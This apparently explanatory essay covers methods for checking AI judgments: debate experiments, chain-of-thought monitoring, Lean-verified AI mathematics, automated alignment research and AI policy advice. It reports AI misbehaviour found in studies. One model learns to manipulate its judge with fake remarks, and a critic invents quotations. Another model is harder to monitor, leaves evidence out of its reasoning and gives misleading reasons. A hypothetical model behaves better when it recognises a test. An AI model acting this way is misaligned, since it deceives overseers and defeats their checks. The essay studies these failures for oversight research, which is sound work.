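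Suppose a government asks whether a new fishing treaty will still be in force in thirty years. The first debater puts the chance at 80%, because 16 of the 20 similar treaties since 1950 are still in force. The second debater replies that 12 of those 16 are less than thirty years old, so it is too early to know whether they will last that long. Of the eight older treaties, only four lasted thirty years, which suggests a chance of 50%. The judge knows nothing about fishing but can look up the dates, and finds that the second debater is right.

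The first debater then argues that this treaty is safer than the older ones because it sets up a court to settle disputes. The judge can check that too. The second debater answers that warming water will drive the fish away from one country's coast, and that this country will then leave the treaty. The judge cannot look that up, so from here on the decision depends on which debater sounds more plausible.

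The debate still exposed a bad statistical argument in 2026 rather than in 2056. But if both debaters are copies of one model and share a false belief about fisheries, neither will challenge it.

### When debate has helped

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. They also measure how well the judge does without help.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges answer questions about the text, and debaters tuned to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Later comparisons found that debate helped less when the judge could see the text, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting useful passages.

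Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on every task when they randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer to argue for. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

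In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to find out what made the difference. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy criticised or endorsed it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

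| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
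| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant, though a simpler prompt halved the first one. In those cases, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

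These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker judge rewarded solutions it rated correct. Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions included remarks written as if they came from the judge or another participant.

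When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, this behaviour did not appear. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters more for tasks without known answers, because developers would not know when to stop training.

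The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. It overwhelmed the judge with long critiques and won almost every time until the researchers limited their length. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it was rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong. Letting the first model reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to fields where nobody can verify the truth.

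*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. The researchers recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about their topic. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers also gave the same debates to AI judges.

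| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate.

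People did improve after the debate, but only to a level not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The percentages for individuals correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92 after the debate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. Confident judgments were more accurate. In a larger pool that included people from the group experiment, accuracy was 61% overall but 75% for the judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were about 28% of the total.

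Carro and colleagues also let AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels of three. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. This counts against the hypothesis that lies are harder to defend, though it may only show that the wrong judges held more firmly to beliefs the researchers had given them. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, which is another reason to prefer judges that don't share the same weaknesses.

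Debate has worked best when a debater could give the judge checkable evidence, such as a passage in a text or an input that makes a program fail. In the treaty example, the judge can check the dates but not the claim that one country will leave.

### Reading what the system wrote

People who deferred to chess engines gave up on following the reasoning. They may be able to follow some of it with general AI, because many systems write out a chain of thought before they answer. If this text contains the reasoning that produced the answer, a person or another AI system can check it for mistakes. A 2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI, according to Gizmodo.

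OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company measured this by having a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI then compared the second model's answers with the known facts.

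Much of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence. When it wrote longer ones, most but not all of the gap closed. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like independent reasons for them.

Astra can also control its chain of thought much better than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of thought of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

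The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on a task that required it to reason in writing. Monitors that could see only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises. It has also said that it needs methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

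The decline may continue for technical reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts worried about Astra's use of looped transformers. This design passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more work without writing it down. The experts mainly feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

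A chain of thought is still worth reading for someone who wants advice about a treaty, because it may reveal a wrong date or a source that doesn't exist. But a sensible chain of thought is weaker evidence than a sensible proof. Each line of a proof has to support the next, while a chain of thought may leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity directly, as they did with AlphaZero and KataGo. But they relied on game results to determine that AlphaZero's concepts were worth learning and to choose which of KataGo's positions to examine. They have no comparable results for a model's reasoning about the next thirty years.

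### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Even if people could inspect a system perfectly, one mathematical result might seem to rule out trusting it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer.
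- A group of people trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level, meaning that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Suppose system A takes a computer program as input and outputs "always finishes", "doesn't always finish" or "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that takes as input another program, P, and a record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with "always finishes", G runs P on the same pair of inputs and returns something different from what P returns. Otherwise G stops immediately.

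If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs P only when A has correctly reported that P will finish. But A can never report this about G. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself and the record of A's verdict, and G would have to return something different from what it returns, which is impossible. People who assume that A is accurate can follow this argument to conclude that G always finishes, and so solve a problem that A cannot.

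The theorem is sound, but it does not show that people are wrong to rely on AI systems in the ordinary way. G is built to defeat A, and A may still answer a vast number of other questions correctly. The definition of trust is also much stricter than the usual one. People who rely on a doctor or a chess engine assume that mistakes are rare enough, not that they never happen. Someone who is 99% sure that A is accurate can use the argument to become at least 99% sure that G finishes, but that is not a proof.

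Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that always finish and give probabilities within 0.25 of the truth. Such a system must decline to answer about some program that provably finishes at least 99% of the time, so the limit remains even when systems can express uncertainty. But neither version is an estimate of how often a fallible adviser will be wrong about treaties or research plans.

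### What known answers can establish

Step checking, debate and monitoring have the same practical limit as the experiments on transfer, because researchers tested them on cases whose answers they already knew. Defenders can reply that the judges in these experiments did not know the answers. In an early example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than both the assistant alone and people without it. They had to decide when to believe the assistant, as must anyone given a judgment that has not been scored against an outcome. If a method helps uninformed judges in mathematics, programming and science, that is some evidence that it will help them elsewhere. Researchers can also use known answers to reject methods that fail.

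This reply is right, but the evidence is strongest for the parts of a long-range judgment that resemble the tested cases, like the statistics in the treaty debate. It is weaker for claims about what a government will do in twenty years, because the judge has nothing to check. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but that test also requires questions with known answers.

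Historical questions would make a closer test. Researchers could hold debates about treaties signed in 1990, with judges who don't know what became of them. However, the answers could leak to the debaters, as they do in backtests of forecasting systems. The test would then differ from a real debate about a treaty's prospects for 2056, in which no debater can know the outcome.

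## Research carried out by general AI systems

Researchers tested step checking and debate on questions whose answers they already knew, but a computer can check a new proof even if nobody knew beforehand that the theorem was true. General AI systems now produce original research in mathematics, machine learning and AI safety, and some of it is much easier to check than the rest. A computer may check a proof within hours, but checking an experiment requires someone who understands what it was supposed to show, and experiments may never settle an argument that a future AI system will be safe.

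### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs under exact rules. A program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from definitions, results it has already accepted, or a few basic assumptions called axioms. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it. An author can cheat in two obvious ways, by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom or by using a keyword that tells Lean to accept a gap, but anyone can search for both.

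The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. A careless author could therefore prove that a − b is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A statement can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other. Nothing can satisfy such conditions, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion drawn from them.

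### The manuscripts OpenAI published

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

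Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 42%, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These counts of flawed proofs are a minimum, because readers had had only four days to look for mistakes.

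For the other 216 or so problems, people have to check written arguments in the usual way. OpenAI has acknowledged that some unformalized results could contain errors and promised to record corrections as new versions. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the group did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

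The success of the formalized results is only weak evidence that the rest are correct. A proof may lack a Lean version because nobody has tried to write one, or because an attempt failed at a step that was wrong. The unformalized proofs are therefore probably less reliable than the formalized ones were before anyone checked them.

Some of the results also depend on each other. One manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the same release, which were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three arguments independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%.

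The best-supported major claim is the proof by OpenAI's model that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, is never zero at points whose real part is above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake in the statement. Someone outside OpenAI has rerun the Lean check.

### Confirming that the statement is the right one

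Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly one half, which implies OpenAI's weaker result about the function. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge published only a four-page note in ordinary language with it.

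The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, on four grounds:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
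- Several proof checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check runs the proof through separately written checkers, in case Lean's kernel has a bug. A bug that never affected human authors might let a false step through somewhere in 17 million lines of machine-written code, but the other checkers are unlikely to contain the same bug. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran such checks and published the log on the day of the announcement, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One independent checker went through the full proof in under 28 minutes. The checks also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Claude helped Sutherland run the checks and had also helped to find the proof, but the result doesn't depend on Claude's opinion, because anyone can run the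 same programs.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because people had written and vetted its formal statement before there was a proof. Someone who formalizes a problem only after finding an answer may be tempted to choose a version that fits the answer.

OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, needed more judgment to assess. The company announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object, which is the first half of another famous open problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists compared about a million lines of Lean with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written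 proof, which remained unpublished. Their confidence therefore rests on their check of what the model proved and on Lean's check that the proof is valid.

### The two Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof that smooth motion can break down, with the speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The announcement included a written paper and a Lean proof.

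Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they don't match. They first show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Somebody who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

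An AI system that formalizes a proof typically revises its Lean version until Lean's kernel accepts it. This process doesn't reward the system for keeping the original reasoning, and if the original proof contains an error, the system has to depart from that proof to succeed.

In OpenAI's case, one lemma of the written paper bounds the solution φ of a certain equation in terms of its input F. Let ‖G‖ₘ stand for the largest value reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order m. The two versions are

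paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where C and K are constants that depend on m but not on F. The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of F, so it is weaker. The difference comes from the proofs, which both add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole numbers. In the paper the terms shrink like the third power of the pair's size, and in Lean like the fourth. Any power above the second is enough for a sum of this kind to be finite, so the paper's version may well be correct. But the Lean proof doesn't establish it. In a second example, a bound on the fluid's pressure, both the formula and the method of proof are different.

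Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The discrepancy therefore barely affects confidence in the theorem. It matters to mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, because they might build on a bound that no computer has checked.

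Repairs made during formalization also make it harder to learn how reliable the model's written arguments are. As OpenAI formalizes more of its October manuscripts, counting how many pass will give too favourable a track record if the formalizing system fixes mistakes along the way.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder, in general, than deciding whether any given computer program will ever finish. Like the theorem about accuracy and trust, this result covers all possible cases. People can still compare one paper with its code, as they did here, though they found it slow.

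By late November the original claim still stood but had not been officially accepted. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians before it will consider a solution. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. Its proof uses an outside force to push the fluid, which the prize rules allow. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed on 20 November that a fluid can break down without any such force. Nobody outside their team could fully check that claim, because they had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step.

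### What a correct proof leaves open

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new or important. In August OpenAI had announced ten other results, on problems that it said had gone at least a decade without progress. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which the experts could recognize only because they knew the literature.

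Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and a formal proof may not help much with that. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98% or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was right, but he told The New York Times that mathematicians had "really wanted to know why it was true" (*With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Hindustan Times). Alpöge admits he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out. Mathematicians had a similar complaint about OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. One told NPR that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

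People can decide whether to believe the theorem despite this lack of understanding. They have better reason to rely on a Lean proof than on a chess engine, because Lean checks the particular result, while trust in the engine rests on its average performance. But people still had to understand the problem well enough to write the formal statement, and that part of the work is much larger in research outside mathematics.

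### Experiments run by AI agents

Some parts of a machine learning experiment can be checked quickly, such as whether the code runs and how well the trained model scores on a test. It takes more judgment to tell whether the experiment answers the question behind it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Like the protein structures used in CASP, the questions were unpublished, so the agents could not simply recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned out similarly.

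With just two cases, the study rules out only success rates above 78%, since agents that produced acceptable research that often would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. The scorers knew their subjects unusually well, but they had answered the same questions themselves and may have been hard on a different approach. Still, the results fit the difference in feedback. An agent can keep fixing its code until it runs, but it gets no feedback during the work that it has chosen an uninformative comparison. The A-Lab's software had a related problem when it efficiently confirmed materials that were not new.

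Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) gave automated researchers problems that came with a measure of success. The automated researchers mitigated ten measurable alignment failures (ways a model's behaviour departs from what people want).

This kind of work is much easier to automate when the results can be measured. Suppose a model tends to abandon correct answers when users object. Researchers can ask it a thousand questions, object to every correct answer and count how often it changes its answer. An automated researcher can then try dozens of changes to training in a day and keep the one that lowers the count most. People can check the result by repeating the test with questions the automated researcher never saw.

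The number of times a model gives in may fall because it has learned to stand firm when an objection looks like the ones in the test. It might still give in to a user who is politely disappointed, or start refusing to admit real mistakes. Comparing the AI systems with human researchers doesn't settle this if both are trying to lower the same count. The comparison would show which group is better at lowering it, but both could miss the same side effect. The ten successes are good evidence that AI can help with failures people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence that it can help with failures nobody has noticed or found a way to count.

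### Carlsmith's two kinds of alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds a plan around this difference in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He separates alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods from conceptual research, which they have to judge mainly by thinking about the arguments. For example, researchers can run an experiment to test whether a training method makes a model more honest on a set of questions, but deciding whether honesty on those questions is a good reason to expect honesty from a far more capable model is conceptual research.

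He expects conceptual research to be harder to automate safely. If an AI system produces a persuasive but mistaken argument, there may be no experiment that would expose the mistake, and human experts often disagree about such arguments. Deliberate deception by an AI system would also be easier in conceptual research.

His plan is to automate the checkable research first and use the results to make it safe to automate the conceptual research. AI systems could run many experiments on how to supervise other AI systems, how to detect deception and how behaviour in training carries over to new situations. These experiments could improve methods such as debate and weak-to-strong training. People would then use the improved methods to supervise AI systems that work on conceptual questions.

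Testing methods from AI systems has an advantage over trusting the systems with everything at once, because people could reject methods that fail before relying on them for anything important. People could also use AI systems they don't fully trust, much as mathematicians can use a proof from any source once the proof checker Lean has accepted it.

The plan's weak point is the step from empirical to conceptual research. As with debate, experiments can test a supervision method only where researchers know the answers, and researchers need a conceptual argument to conclude that the method will also work on conceptual questions. Carlsmith could reasonably reply that the plan needs only better supervision than people would have had without it, not certainty. But people would still have no measure of how much better the supervision is.

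### Misleading conclusions without sabotage

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could lead to misleading conclusions about whether an AI system is safe, even without deliberate deception or sabotage by AI. Researchers judge a system's overall safety by combining many pieces of evidence. The risk arises because this involves fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and which people struggle to supervise.

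Suppose an AI developer wants to know how often a new model would deceive its users. Automated researchers run 100 studies, all competent and honestly reported. But all 100 use artificial conversations that the model can recognize as tests, and it behaves better when it recognizes one. A reviewer who checked any single study would find no error in the code or the statistics. The mistake lies in relying on such conversations in every study, and in treating the results as evidence of how the model would behave with real users.

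Human researchers share blind spots because they read the same papers, use the same tests and sometimes work for the company whose product they are assessing. It is therefore fair to require only that an automated assessment be better than the human one it replaces. But automation could make shared blind spots worse. A hundred automated researchers might be copies of one model, without the varied training and habits of a hundred human teams. They could also produce studies faster than people could think about what was missing from them.

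### Why shared errors do not average out

Averaging many results normally makes an estimate more accurate, because some errors are too high and others too low. This works much less well when the errors are correlated. Suppose that each of n results has an error with variance s², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum is ns² + n(n − 1)rs², since there are n individual variances and n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

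s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The second term shrinks as researchers add results, but the first term stays. The table gives the variance of the average as a share of the variance of a single result:

| Number of results | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 37% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9% | 30.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 30.1% |

If results have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, averaging 100 of them leaves about 31% of the variance of a single result. The 100 results are then only about as informative as three independent ones, and another 900 would add almost nothing.

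The problem may not be visible in the results. In the deception example, suppose that each study's estimate typically misses the truth by 10 percentage points, and that the errors have a correlation of 0.3. The average of the estimates then typically misses by about 5.5 points. But a shared error moves all the estimates together without spreading them out, so an analyst who assumed independence and looked only at how much the studies disagreed would calculate a typical error of about 0.8 points. The analyst might report a deception rate of 2%, plus or minus one or two points, when the real rate could easily be 8%.

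Reducing the correlation therefore helps more than adding studies. Ten results with a correlation of 0.1 give a better average than any number of results with a correlation of 0.3. A developer could give the same question to models from different companies and to human teams, and ask some of them to look for reasons the existing tests might mislead. The mathematicians who checked the Riemann proof similarly ran checkers written by different authors. Models from different companies may still share much of their training data, so using several of them doesn't guarantee a low correlation.

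Researchers could estimate how correlated the errors of different AI systems are by giving the systems old studies with known flaws, or new ones with planted flaws, and counting how often they miss the same flaws. If the systems usually miss the same ones, people should treat their agreement as little more than one opinion. The estimate applies only to the kinds of flaw the testers thought to include, and the correlation may be higher for flaws that neither people nor AI systems have yet recognized.

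## Advice on policy and strategy

Governments have begun to ask general AI systems about industrial policy, but they may never learn whether the advice was good, even after they have followed it and seen what happened. Testers also can't plant a flaw in such a policy, as they can in an old study, because nobody knows what a sound version looks like.

### Why results may not score the advice

Suppose a government asks an AI system how to get more small firms to use AI. The system recommends giving firms £2,000 vouchers for staff training, and the government agrees. At the time, 20% of small firms use AI, and three years later 35% do.

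The 15-point rise doesn't show how much the vouchers helped, because firms were taking up AI anyway. The policy added two points if 33% of firms would have adopted AI without vouchers, but ten if only 25% would have. Nobody can observe which is true, because the government did issue the vouchers. Good advice can also look bad for the same reason. In a recession, adoption might have stayed at 20% with vouchers and fallen to 15% without them, so the vouchers would have looked useless despite adding five points.

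The government wanted firms to use AI to become more productive, but a firm may need ten years to reorganise its work around a new technology. By then, later governments will have changed taxes and regulations that also affect productivity.

Unlike a weather forecast, advice can also change what it predicts. If the government announces in spring that vouchers will arrive in autumn, firms that would have paid for training in summer may wait. Adoption then dips before the vouchers arrive and jumps afterwards, making the vouchers look more effective than they are. A warning can instead look wrong because people acted on it, as when an adviser predicts that a bank will fail and the government rescues it.

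People may disagree about what counts as success even when they have all the numbers. Suppose the vouchers raise output per worker by 3% and cut employment in small firms by 2%. A finance minister and a trade union could both accept those figures, yet the minister might call the result a success and the union might call it a failure.

### How predictable strategy is

Kahneman and Klein held that skilled intuition requires a predictable environment and good feedback. In an interview, McKinsey Quarterly asked them whether executives' experience counts when they enter a market, buy a company or invest in research. Klein answered that none of these decisions takes place in a highly predictable environment, but he thought they had enough structure for executives to treat a gut feeling as one piece of evidence. He considered most corporate decisions far more predictable than picking individual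 stocks.

Kahneman was more doubtful. He said he would trust surgeons who had done the same operation many times, but he trusted intuition less when a problem was nearly unique. He also said that a little success is enough to make leaders overconfident, and that some owe their reputations to risks that reasonable people would not have taken.

A general AI may have read about thousands of corporate takeovers, far more than any executive will carry out. If Klein is right that strategy has some structure, the AI may have learned some of it. But as in the voucher example, the accounts it read describe what happened after each takeover but not what would have happened without it.

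### What two governments have done

In March 2025, New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. Kyle had asked, "Why is AI adoption so slow in the UK small and medium business community?" Willison (2025) confirmed the wording with the reporter. ChatGPT listed ten barriers (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*). Kyle also asked which podcasts he should appear on (The Independent, *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*).

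His department said that his use of ChatGPT did not replace advice from officials, according to UKTN's *Tech secretary turns to ChatGPT for advice on AI, podcasts and quantum* (2025). The coverage mentions no plan to evaluate ChatGPT's answer and doesn't show whether it influenced any decision. Officials could have checked part of the answer by surveying small firms about what was holding them back, but that would not have told them which barrier to remove first.

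Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used chatbots for ministerial business since they took office in September 2025. A government spokesperson said that ministers make the final decisions. The government uses an AI tool called Consult, which has helped analyse more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. That work is much easier to check than policy advice, because officials can read a sample of the responses.

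The United Arab Emirates has gone further. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that an AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from 2026 (The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025)). On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject that comes before ministers. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), the system will also link new subjects to past Cabinet decisions and give a final recommendation on each one.

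Emirati experts told WAM, the state news agency, that the system will not replace ministers' judgment (*Emirati experts*, 2026). But the Cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, and the announcement leaves open how much of that work people will do. The government aims more broadly to move half of its sectors and services within two years to AI that can act and decide by itself (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*).

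The Dubai Media Office's official statement, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, mentions no evaluation of the adviser. The government may have planned one without announcing it. The statement does report that a new AI curriculum went through a pilot and an evaluation before the Cabinet extended it to every school. Sultan AlRaeesi, one of the experts WAM interviewed, said AI's growing role in policy needs clear rules on validation and accountability.

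The system will also follow up on how ministries carry out decisions, which could supply some of the missing results. But it would then be reporting on policies it had recommended, and Goldman's comparison of drug studies showed why someone else should do that. The Cabinet could make it easier for outsiders to score the advice by requiring a dated forecast with each recommendation, such as how many firms will claim a voucher in the first year, and by having the national auditor keep a record of the forecasts.

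### The proposal for "AI intellectuals"

Some people want developers to build "AI intellectuals", systems that do the strategic analysis people now expect from consultants, think tanks and well-known commentators. Proponents say these systems should earn trust through verifiable results. They suggest testing them on forecasts, on strategy games such as Civilization, and on predicting what particular experts would conclude after careful thought. People could also check the systems' facts and look for contradictions.

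The proposal comes with examples of questions that such a system might answer. They differ greatly in how much of the answer anyone could verify:

| Question | What people could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Which health measures would help most people? | Predictions of trial results, made before the trials report | How to weigh a longer life against a more enjoyable one |
| Which companies should replace their chief executive? | Share prices after actual replacements | How the same companies would have done under the old chief executive |
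| What strategic mistakes is Microsoft making? | The facts and short-term forecasts behind each criticism | Whether a different strategy would have earned more |
| Which systems of government are best for economic growth? | Historical facts and consistency between answers | What caused growth, with fewer than 200 countries to compare and no experiments |

The health question is the most promising because researchers complete many trials every year. A system that predicted the trials' results would build a track record on questions close to the ones people want answered. Companies also replace chief executives often enough to provide plenty of results, but they tend to do so when they are in trouble, so a later recovery might have happened anyway. For the last two questions, people could check almost everything except the conclusion.

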